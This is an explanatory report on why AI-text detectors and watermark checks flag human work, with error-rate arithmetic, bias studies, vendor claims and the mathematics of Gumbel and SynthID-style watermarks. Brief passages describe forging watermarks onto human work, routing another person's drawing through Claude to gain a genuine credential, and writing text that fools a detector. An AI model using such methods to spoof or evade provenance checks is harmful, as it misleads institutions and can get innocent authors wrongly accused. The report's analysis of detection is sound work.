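# When human work is flagged as AI-made: false positives and what an author can prove

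## What does it mean for a work to be wrongly flagged as AI-made?

Universities, publishers and online platforms now use software to judge whether a piece of writing or a picture came from an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude. A flag is a tool's judgment that AI made all or part of a work. These tools sometimes flag works that people made themselves. The author then has to dispute a judgment based on statistics or hidden data, and may have little evidence beyond an account of how they made the work. How much that account helps depends on which technique produced the flag and what exactly went wrong.

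### Where flags come from

A detector is software that estimates how closely a work resembles AI output, using only the work's features and no help from the AI's maker. Early text detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model would rate each word in a text. Pangram, a company that sells a newer detector, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I'm going to take my dog for a". A model rates "walk" or "run" as very likely next words and "harbinger" as very unlikely. The more predictable a text's words were, the likelier an early detector was to call it AI-made. People also write predictable sentences, so these tools often flagged structured human prose. Newer detectors also look at habits of phrasing, and some give a separate verdict for each passage. In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, the publishing commentator Friedman (2026) describes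 how Pangram's tool may rate the first seven paragraphs of a chapter as human and the next 18 as AI.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system puts into its output and that a matching key can find. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". The watermark replaces the random number that would ordinarily decide between them with a secret key and the few preceding words, and anyone who holds the key can later check whether a long run of such choices fits. Images can carry comparable patterns in their pixels. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023 and had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content with it by the time of Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Each maker's key finds only that maker's marks. According to Anthropic's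 *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text check is available only to bodies such as regulators, media and educational organisations, and to some companies with their own legal duties. A university may therefore be able to run a test that the accused student cannot.

Content Credentials are signed data that travel with a file and record which device or program made or changed it. They follow C2PA, an open standard named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG image, it adds a signed note that Claude made or processed the file. Cameras and photo editors add the same kind of note, so a credential can also support a claim that a picture was taken with a camera. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that the signature can show that nobody has tampered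 with the note since it was signed, but not that the note was accurate. For example, a camera may sign an image that its own AI software has already altered. The note is also easy to lose, because social media platforms often strip such data from files, and raw text cannot carry it from one document to another.

A detector guesses at a work's origin from its appearance, whereas a watermark or credential is a trace left by a particular tool, which engineers call provenance information. *SynthID-Image*, a 2025 paper on Google's image watermark, warns that public debate tends to confuse the two. It argues that establishing provenance is "materially different" from detecting AI content, and that detectors are generally less reliable. A watermark flag is therefore harder to dispute, but it supports only a narrow claim. Anthropic's mark indicates that Claude was probably involved with a text at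 some point, and Anthropic states that the mark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how often a tool makes mistakes. To define them, suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through one, 100 written by AI and 900 by students.

| | Tool flags the essay | Tool does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made essays | 90 | 10 | 100 |
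| Human-made essays | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flag on a human-made work, and the table has 18 of them. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made works that the tool flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. A false negative is an AI-made work that the tool fails to flag, and the table has ten. The base rate is the share of AI-made works among all the works examined, here 10%.

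A false-positive rate of 2% means that the tool flags 2% of human-written essays. The share of its flags that are mistaken can be much higher. In the table, the tool raises 108 flags and 18 of them, or one in six, are mistaken. This share also changes with the base rate, even if the tool stays the same. If AI had written only ten of the 1,000 essays, the tool would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so roughly two flags in three would be of innocent students' work.

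Published false-positive rates may count sentences or whole documents. According to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, acknowledged a 4% false-positive rate for sentences in 2023. At that rate, the detector would flag an average of two sentences in a 50-sentence essay that a student wrote alone, which is different from flagging 4% of essays. Watermark detection can also produce false positives, because any detector for a hidden watermark has some chance of finding a mark that is not there, according to NIST.

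The table has one row for essays made by a person and one for essays made by an AI system, but many disputed works fit neither.

### Four situations behind one complaint

People use the phrase "wrong flag" for at least four situations, and they call for different answers.

In the simplest case, no AI touched the work and the tool was wrong. Writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives clear examples, because ChatGPT cannot have produced it. The ABA Journal reports that Antony Haynes, a lawyer, gave ChatGPT seven 500-word excerpts from his own pre-pandemic writing and asked which of them AI had written. ChatGPT put the chance at 30% or more for every excerpt, and at 60% to 80% for one. This illustrates the mistake, but it is poor evidence of how often proper detectors err, because ChatGPT was not built as one. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher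 ran 278 student responses from before the launch through the detector Pangram, which rated every one as human. Real images can be wrongly flagged for other reasons. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, a detection company, told NewsGuard, which rates news sites, that resizing or compressing a real image can be enough to get it flagged, and that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can also mislead a tool.

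A much more common case, perhaps, is the author who wrote the work and then had AI correct, translate or partly rewrite it. The result is usually called an AI-assisted work. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* describes students who wrote their own papers but are flagged because they used a lot of AI to "clean up" the prose. Watermarks raise the same difficulty. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the entire original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that proofreading alone may trigger a mark, while Anthropic's own longer explanation adds that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation may be too little for the check to detect. The two accounts are compatible, because the mark's strength depends on how many of the final words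 the AI chose.

The ethicists Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that watermark signals do not fade in proportion to human effort. An artist may take a first sketch from an image generator and then paint over it by hand for days. A label based on the watermark would leave out the painting if the mark survives and the generator if it does not. They conclude that a yes-or-no label cannot describe such a work, and the technical record supports them on the narrow point about degrees of involvement.

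Whether a flag on an AI-assisted work counts as wrong depends on the rule in force, which the detector doesn't take into account. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal that instructors must have evidence, beyond the detector's result, that a student used AI "in an unauthorized way". Under a rule like that, using AI for permitted proofreading is not an offence, even if the detector flags the work. Some literary agencies' contracts prohibit AI use, and the same proofreading might breach them.

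Sometimes someone other than the author used the AI. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, over strong suspicions of AI use. Readers had complained about the prose for months, and the New York Times had approached the company with evidence. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), Ballard said that the writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without telling her. The Washington Times (2026) describes the editor as an acquaintance she had hired while the book was still self-published. Nobody has established whether Ballard's account is true, and she declined to explain how the editing was done, citing her plans for legal action. If her account is true, the book was edited with AI, but she was wrongly suspected of using it.

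The rarest situation, as far as the evidence goes, is a third party putting an AI mark on someone else's work. Germani and Spitale cite research in which watermarks were forged onto genuine human work, and NIST reports successful forgeries against a wide variety of image watermarks. For text, NIST describes an attack in which researchers used their own unmarked model to produce passages that detectors attributed to another company's model 80% of the time. That attack forged the mark on new text and did not plant it in an existing essay. These are research demonstrations, and NIST names no author who has been harmed by one. Planting a mark might not require forgery. A Claude credential records only that Claude processed a file, so someone could have Claude convert another person's drawing and then circulate the output with a genuine Claude credential, though the artist would still have the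 original without it.

### What "I wrote this" leaves open

The lawyer with his old essays, the student who had her own paper tidied up, the novelist whose editor went behind her back and the artist whose drawing somebody else had processed could all honestly say "I wrote this." That statement is about authorship, while a flag is about how a text reads or which program handled it. The two directly contradict each other only when no AI touched the work and the tool misfired, and only then is the flag a plain error. A planted mark is different because the checking tool reads it correctly, but the history it implies is false. The flag still counts as a false positive, since a person made the work, but a more accurate tool would not prevent it.

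A person who had a chatbot write an entire work can also falsely claim, "I wrote this." A university or publisher therefore learns little from that statement until it knows what the person means by "wrote" and what evidence supports the claim.

Two kinds of evidence can support a claim that a flagged work is human-made. One is testimony, which is what the author, or someone who saw the work being made, says about how it was made. Witnesses can testify only to what they know. Ballard can describe her own drafting, but only the editor can describe the editing, and an author whose work carries a planted mark may have no idea who planted it. Testimony is also more useful when it is detailed. "I wrote it in German and had Claude translate it" explains a watermark, which a bare denial does not.

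A process record is the material produced while making a work, such as drafts, version history, typing logs and layered image files. It can decide a case. The ABA Journal describes a law student accused of using AI for an appellate brief she had spent eight weeks on. She had kept extensive documentation, along with feedback from her instructor, which was evidence from someone other than the accused. The school dismissed the case entirely.

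The debut novelist who wrote *Wild Horse Country* had both sorts of evidence and fared worse. Her agent had asked at the start whether she had used AI, and she had said categorically that she had not. After a publisher raised concerns in November 2026, she produced 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. The agent acknowledged all this in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, but still wrote of a significant question mark over the book. Friedman thinks the drafts could not have settled it, because writers can load their notes and half-finished chapters into an AI system and revise with it over many conversations, producing many drafts while relying heavily on AI. This is a fair objection to treating drafts as proof that no AI was involved, but it has less force when the accusation is that a chatbot produced the whole text from a prompt.

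### A short chronology

- **2022:** The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the approach from which Claude's text watermark descends. ChatGPT launched in November.
- **2023:** Detectors came into use against chatbot text, and doubts about them followed quickly. In July, Fortune (2023) reported findings that they were strongly biased against people writing in English as a second language. Google introduced SynthID.
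- **2024:** Google DeepMind published its watermark for text in the journal *Nature*, and NIST issued its overview of marking and detection in November.
- **June and July 2026:** On 10 June the EU published a voluntary code for companies that must mark AI output, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Anthropic and Google were among those that signed in July.
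- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Coverage was uneven at the start: Search Engine Journal found that Google was marking text from its Gemini app, while OpenAI listed marks for images and audio but none for text.

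## How often do AI-text detectors flag human writing, and why?

Most AI-text detectors either measure how predictable a text's words are or use a neural network trained on very large numbers of examples to separate human from AI writing. Both kinds can flag human writing, though for different reasons. Researchers have measured false-positive rates from zero to 100%, depending on the tool, the kind of writing and the year.

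### Scoring predictability

To measure predictability, a detector needs a language model of its own, which need not be the model under suspicion. The detector runs the text through that model and records how probable the model rated each word, given all the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define the entropy of a text of N words as the average of these probabilities on a logarithmic scale, with the sign reversed:

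entropy = −(1/N) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2, given word 1) + … + log P(word N, given all earlier words)]

Perplexity is the exponential of entropy, so the two measures always rank texts in the same order. Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, the same as if four words had been equally likely at every step. If the third word's probability were instead 1/1,000, the product would be 1/8,000, the cube root 1/20, and the perplexity 20. A single unlikely word can change a short text's score a lot, which is one reason detectors do worse on short passages.

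Many of these tools look for low burstiness as well as low perplexity. Burstiness is how much the surprise varies across a text. People often follow a plain sentence with an unusual one, while AI prose is usually more even. Some researchers instead measure burstiness by how much sentence length varies. The detector GPTZero began with perplexity and burstiness, and according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested it in 2026, it still relies on them.

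Human writing can be predictable too. A perplexity detector flags the Declaration of Independence as AI text because language models were trained on it and can reproduce it almost word for word. Writing in conventional genres can also be predictable. Al Ali and colleagues measured entropy in Czech text and found an average of 3.30 for ordinary published prose, 2.14 for AI imitations of it, and 2.34 for student thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. A cut-off halfway between the human and AI prose averages would flag most of those abstracts.

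### Learning from examples

The other design doesn't explicitly measure predictability. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram's founders trained their detector. They collected about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. For each one they used in training, they had a chatbot write a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a three-star review of a certain restaurant, the prompt asked for a three-star review of that restaurant. Without the mirrors, the network could have learned to separate the two groups by subject or length and learned nothing about AI prose.

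This worked up to a point, but accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text and did not rise above 98%, apparently because most examples were so easy that the network had nothing left to learn from them. Emi and Spero then turned to hard-negative mining, which focuses training on the human texts that the network mistakes for AI output. They ran the partly trained network over the whole pool of human documents and took up to 10,000 false positives from each kind of text. They added these texts and chatbot-written mirrors of them to the training set, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle until the results stopped improving.

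Emi and Spero report that the false-positive rate, averaged over ten kinds of text, fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on documents held out of training. For encyclopaedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These are a company's own measurements, on documents from the same collections it trained on. On a separate benchmark of 1,976 texts, some gathered by hand from websites, Pangram's false-positive rate was about 0.7%, against 2% for GPTZero. When Emi and Spero excluded all email from training and then tested the network on the energy company Enron's email archive, it flagged 0.8% of the messages. Error rates seem to rise as the writing differs more from the training documents, and the 28 million documents included 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing.

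A trained network can also pick up cues that no reader would notice. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on Czech texts, and it did surprisingly well on essays by native schoolchildren. The files contained non-breaking spaces, invisible formatting characters that made the network more likely to classify the essays as human-written. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false-positive rate on those essays rose from 28% to 58%.

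### Moving the threshold

Detectors of both designs usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the score as s, between 0 and 1, and the threshold as τ. The false-positive rate is the probability that s ≥ τ for a human text, and the false-negative rate is the probability that s < τ for an AI text. As τ rises, the false-positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false-negative rate rises or stays the same.

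The two economists, both at the University of Chicago, ran 1,992 human passages from before 2020 through several detectors, along with AI versions of the same passages. These are some of their results at three thresholds, with the misses counted on text from one model, Claude Opus 4:

| Detector | Threshold | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 0.27% | 29.9% |
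| | 0.5 | 0.11% | 37.3% |
| | 0.9 | 0.11% | 42.4% |
| Pangram | 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.2% |
| | 0.5 | 0% | 2.2% |
| | 0.9 | 0% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.1 | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| | 0.5 | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| | 0.9 | 0.71% | 3.0% |

At the strictest threshold, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about three fewer human passages than at the loosest, but it missed another eighth of the AI text. GPTZero wrongly flagged the same human passages at every threshold in this range, because they all scored above 0.9.

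A score of 0.7 from one tool doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another, because each company builds its own scale and keeps the details private. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution first choose the false-positive rate it can accept, such as 0.5%, which they call a policy cap. It would then adjust each tool's threshold until the tool stays under that cap on a sample of human text. Pangram was the only detector they tested that could meet a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. A university could set thresholds this way using an archive of its own students' old essays.

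Turnitin has chosen, on behalf of the universities that use its detector, to miss some AI text in order to limit false positives. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*) that the company does not report AI scores below 20% and tests to keep false positives under 1%.

### From 61% to almost none

The study that gave detectors a bad reputation, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), tested seven popular detectors on two sets of human essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were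 flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to perplexity. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate dropped to under 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. An honest student could therefore look more human to a detector by running an essay through a chatbot. The samples were small, and the 61% applies to the tools of early 2023, most of which ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

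Two years later Jabarian and Imas got very different numbers from commercial tools, as the table above shows. An older, free detector still labelled about 90% of the human passages as AI, even at the strictest threshold. Their test is biased in the detectors' favour, though. The human passages came from public collections, such as pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and news articles. Detector companies train on public text of this kind, so some of the passages may have been in a tool's training data. The sample also contained no student essays.

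Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of roughly 500 words, all from before 2022. The passages came from 99 well-known authors, five from each, and were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. That is about one fiction passage in ten, whereas Originality.ai flagged only about one novel excerpt in 400 in Jabarian and Imas's test. The two tests used different versions, settings and fiction, and neither shows which of these caused the gap. The gap does suggest that a false positive rate for fiction from one study shouldn't be applied to another.

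Finding no flags in Epoch AI's 495 human passages doesn't prove a false-positive rate of zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages, or about one in 170, would still have a 5% chance (0.994^495) of flagging none of them. Dividing three by the number of texts gives roughly the same upper limit. The real uncertainty is larger, because five passages by one author are not five independent trials. If a tool tends to flag either all of a person's writing or none of it, Epoch AI in effect tested 99 writers, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.

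Well-known authors are also unlike most people whose work is checked by these tools. They write fluently and in a recognisable voice, while a student writing a lab report in a second language may do neither. The 278 student responses in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* are more typical, because they are everyday coursework. The teacher sampled about 50 a term from his students' wiki pages. Pangram flagged none of them, but by the same shortcut its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.1%, and all the responses come from one course.

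Much the best evidence on this point appeared in September 2026. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six yearly intakes date from before anyone could have made much use of ChatGPT. (The 2022 deadline fell one day after its launch.) Admissions essays are private, so the detectors are unlikely to have trained on them, and the applicants were ordinary candidates, about half of whom came from abroad. This table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates for those three intakes:

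| Verdict counted as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The strict verdicts are rarely wrong. But both tools can also call a document "mixed" (part human and part AI), and that label is much less reliable as evidence of AI use. In the worst year, Pangram labeled at least one essay "AI" or "mixed" for about one applicant in eight. Some of those applicants may have used AI, since language models existed before ChatGPT, but Isley and colleagues think such use was negligible. Epoch AI saw no "mixed" verdicts on its 495 human passages, so professional authors may be less likely than applicants to get them.

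### Vendors' claims and the critics' tests

Pangram advertises a much lower false positive rate than any outside test could confirm. In *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?*, its chief executive, Spero (2025), puts the rate at 1 in 10,000 across tens of millions of documents, and says the tool is most reliable on texts of more than a few hundred words in complete sentences. An outsider would need about 30,000 human documents without a single flag to support that figure with 95% confidence. Isley and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. If 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants had an essay that Pangram labelled "AI", and each sent in five, the rate per essay was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,000. That is still low, but 4 to 10 times the advertised figure.

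Pangram also publishes more than one false-positive rate. The essayist deBoer reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that the company gives an overall rate of 0.19%, which is nineteen times the 1 in 10,000 it gives for academic essays. The company's claim of "99.98% accuracy", which the news outlet Indicator quotes, is even harder to interpret, because accuracy combines false positives with false negatives and depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the test.

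Turnitin's public figures are less precise. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, its chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, counting a document as flagged only if the tool marks at least 20% of its text as AI. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that the company had checked this on 800,000 pieces of writing from before GPT. The rate is this low largely because of the 20% floor. At the 4% error rate for sentences that the company has acknowledged, a human-written essay would usually score well below 20%, and since the 2023 update Turnitin has marked scores that low with an asterisk. It also raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. Spero, who sells a competing product, says Turnitin advertises about 1 in 200, which is consistent with "below 1%".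 Epoch AI, Jabarian and Imas, and Isley and colleagues all left Turnitin out of their tests, so the evidence for its rate comes mostly from the company itself.

Requarth, a writer who teaches at New York University, attacked Pangram in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (2026) for using its own verdicts to shame journalists in public, and cited newspaper op-eds that had scored differently on different scans. After speaking to independent computer scientists, he added a correction to the top of the article on 17 April 2026, accepting that Pangram is quite accurate on text that is entirely AI-made, even when it is short. He still doubts that companies' error rates hold outside the laboratory. He also cites a calculation by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that if colleges scanned everything, even a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a false accusation for 5%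 to 10% of students at some point in their degrees.

A reader accused deBoer of using AI in an old post, and Pangram labeled the 300-word section in question 100% AI with high confidence, though deBoer says he uses no AI at all. He then set out to write a paragraph that would fool the tool, and in about fifteen minutes he produced a hundred stiff words on free school lunches that Pangram rated 100% AI. A founder of Pangram replied in the comments that anyone can trick any classifier on purpose, much as a gun-shaped object will set off an airport scanner, and that such cases should be kept separate from error rates in the general population.

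The founder is right that a trick paragraph can't show how often Pangram errs. DeBoer's reply that some people write like that without trying is also fair, and the trick does show that the verdict depends on style. Indicator's audit also suggests this. Pangram labeled as human 86% of 588 AI-written samples that Indicator had designed to exploit a weakness for rhyme and repetition, and slight changes in word order could reverse its verdict on a short passage. That experiment measured missed AI text, so it gives no false-positive rate, and the auditor was fairly impressed with the tool.

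Requarth points out that people now read a great deal of AI prose and pick up its habits. As human and AI writing grow more alike, even the best possible detector must make more mistakes. Most of the error rates above come from writing that predates ChatGPT. If students in 2026 write a little more like chatbots than students in 2019 did, those figures understate today's error rate, and nobody knows by how much.

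### Which writers do detectors flag most?

For people writing in English as a second language, the risk of a false flag now depends heavily on the tool. Al Ali and colleagues ran Liang's 91 TOEFL essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector, which flagged 23.1% of them and none of the American pupils' essays. That is much lower than the earlier 61%, but still a serious bias. Perplexity no longer explains it, since Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays, none of 3,907 essays by English learners in American schools, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. Those are the company's own results, but Isley and colleagues support them, having found no sign that international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores were more likely to be falsely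 flagged. Those applicants were applying to a competitive master's programme, though, and may write better English than most learners.

Bias can also vary by language. In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found that non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native pupils' essays, the opposite of the English result. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammar mistakes make it less so, and Czech has many word endings to get wrong. None of their three detectors was consistently biased against the non-native writers.

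Free AI-text detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers from Wordvice, an editing company where one of them works. Each manuscript came in two versions, before and after editing by a native speaker. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. One detector flagged every document, three others flagged more than 99%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. After editing, the false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT. So a researcher who pays a human editor to polish a paper may make a flag more or less likely, depending on which detector the journal uses. Park and colleagues tested no commercial tools, which is an important gap because those are what most universities pay for.

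Autistic writers have complained for some time that detectors single them out. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were flagged more often, and the autism forums had shorter posts, but a gap of 1.7% to 1.2% remained when every post was cut to exactly 300 words. Posts in both groups were about equally predictable, so predictability doesn't explain the difference, and Chambers and Kelley could not say what does. They could only infer who was autistic from where people posted, and their detector was an obsolete one that OpenAI built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. The effect was small, and nobody has yet shown whether it also occurs in current commercial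 detectors.

In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. These were accusations, not detector results, so the difference may come from teachers rather than software.

There is less direct evidence on people who simply write to a formula, and the closest comes from the Czech thesis abstracts. A word-counting classifier that Al Ali and colleagues built flagged 80% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT, and their neural network flagged between 35% and 66%, depending on how they trained it. Plagramme flagged 4%. A commercial detector with wider training seems to make far fewer errors on a rigid genre, but 4% was still higher than Plagramme's rate on any of the Czech school and learner essays.

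### What "78% AI" means

In Pangram and Turnitin, a result of "78% AI" means that the tool judges 78% of the text to be AI-made. In a 1,000-word essay, roughly 780 words would fall in passages that the tool attributes to AI. Many people misread the figure as a 78% chance that AI wrote the text. Pangram shows its confidence on a separate line, which according to deBoer appears only when confidence is high.

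A detector can be right that AI was involved and still be badly wrong about how much of the text is AI-written. DeBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017. The result was 23% AI by word count, but Pangram rated it 100% AI. Pangram's founder explained that the current version judges segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, so a clear AI passage gets the whole segment rated as AI. This probably also explains how Pangram could rate his 5,000-word essay 100% human and one 300-word section of it 100% AI. When he submitted the section alone, the segments began and ended in different places. He could then cut the section into smaller pieces that Pangram rated as human.

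The University of Wisconsin-Superior's Canvas guide for instructors explains that Turnitin divides a submission into overlapping segments, scores each for how likely it is that AI wrote it, and shows the average. Instructors then read this average likelihood as the share of the text that AI wrote. GPTZero calculates how likely a document is to be human, AI or mixed, and reports the most likely of the three.

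A detector's score is less reliable on a short text. Pangram accepts texts as short as 50 words. On passages shorter than that, Jabarian and Imas found that it wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, while its rate on novels and CVs was zero. Pangram's founder told deBoer that "100% AI" on a 5,000-word essay carries much more weight than "100% AI" on a single paragraph, and that the company was still working out how to make this clear to users.

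## Can a watermark mark a person's own writing?

A watermark checker can flag a person's own writing, but seldom for the reasons that mislead AI detectors. It tests whether the words fit a secret key, not whether the prose is stiff, simple or formulaic. Someone writing without the key can match it only by luck. Such matches are rare, and their odds are easy to calculate. A person's work can also carry a watermark because an AI system edited or translated it, or because someone forged the mark. AI editing is probably a far more common cause than chance.

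### How a key settles the choice of words

For each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate software, the sampler, draws one at random. In an example from Raschka's slides, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the model might follow "The weather today is cold and" with "grey" at 50%, "overcast" at 30%, "gloomy" at 15% and "cloudy" at 5%. The watermarks that Google and Anthropic use leave these probabilities unchanged and change where the sampler gets its random numbers.

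Scott Aaronson proposed a way to watermark a language model's text in 2022, and *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) sets out the steps. To choose each word, the sampler feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function, a scrambling procedure that always turns the same input into the same output. The output looks random to anyone without the key, and it gives a number U between 0 and 1 for every word the model could use next. The sampler picks the word with the largest U^(1/p), where p is the word's probability.

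Suppose the key gives "grey" the number 0.4, "overcast" 0.9, "gloomy" 0.6 and "cloudy" 0.95. The results are 0.16, 0.70, 0.03 and 0.36, so the sampler writes "overcast", which has the highest result. Over many different contexts, each word still appears in proportion to its probability, so readers notice nothing. A checker with the key can recompute U for every word in a finished text. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a person's writing, but tend to be closer to 1 in marked text.

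*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder method that is easier to picture. The sampler uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The checker counts green tokens. In one example, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so 36 tokens written by a person should have contained about nine green ones. The AI's text contained 28, which would happen by luck about six times in 100 trillion. Because this method changes the model's probabilities, it can make the writing worse.

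Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each word through a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that the key and the last four tokens determine whether each word gets a 0 or a 1 in every round, or "layer". The sampler draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher number wins each pairing, and ties are broken at random. Raschka's example has three layers and eight candidates, four of which are "grey". "Grey" has the numbers 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" has 0, 1, 0. They meet in the last round, where "grey" wins because its third number is higher.

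Such a tournament can leave a trace only where the model had more than one likely word to choose from. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the academic research group blog Blopig, points out that a word with a probability of 94% will fill nearly every place in the draw and win whatever its numbers are.

Claude's watermark, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text. According to Blopig, Anthropic has not said which settings the watermark uses. The calculations below use 30 layers, as Dathathri and colleagues did in most of their experiments, so they illustrate the method and do not describe Claude's own checker.

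### The test, with numbers

The checker slides along the text, recomputes the 0s and 1s for every word, and takes their average. In a person's writing each one behaves like a coin toss, with an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. A text of n tokens and m layers has m × n tosses, so the standard deviation of the average is

√(1/(4mn))

With 30 layers and 300 tokens there are 9,000 tosses, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.0053. A text that averages 0.52 is therefore about 3.8 standard deviations above a half, which is a z-score of 3.8. A person's text would score that high about once in 13,500 times.

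This figure is the false-positive rate of a checker that flags everything scoring 0.52 or more. It isn't the probability that the author of a flagged text is innocent, which also depends on the base rate.

Whoever runs the checker chooses the threshold. Dathathri and colleagues reported how much watermarked text they could detect at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a 300-token text is flagged if its average score is above about 0.512. If a university checked 10,000 honest essays of that length, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them at the 1% setting, and probably one or none with a threshold of 0.52. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a checker that gives no verdict when the score is unclear, which lowers the error rate on the texts it does judge.

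Watermark detection avoids the bias that Liang and colleagues found in early detectors. A student with a small English vocabulary is no more likely to match the key than a novelist. Famous texts, which perplexity detectors tend to flag, are safe too. When the next word is predictable, the tournament has no alternatives to choose between, so even a copy of the Declaration of Independence generated by Claude would carry hardly any watermark.

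Checking the same text again with the same key gives the same result, so a person's essay that matched by luck will match every time. A different essay by the same author would be a new test.

The chance of wrongly flagging at least one honest review also grows with the number of reviews checked. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) recommends controlling that chance across the whole batch. To keep it under 1% for 10,000 reviews, a checker could limit the chance of a false flag to one in a million for each review, which would raise the threshold in the example from 0.52 to about 0.525.

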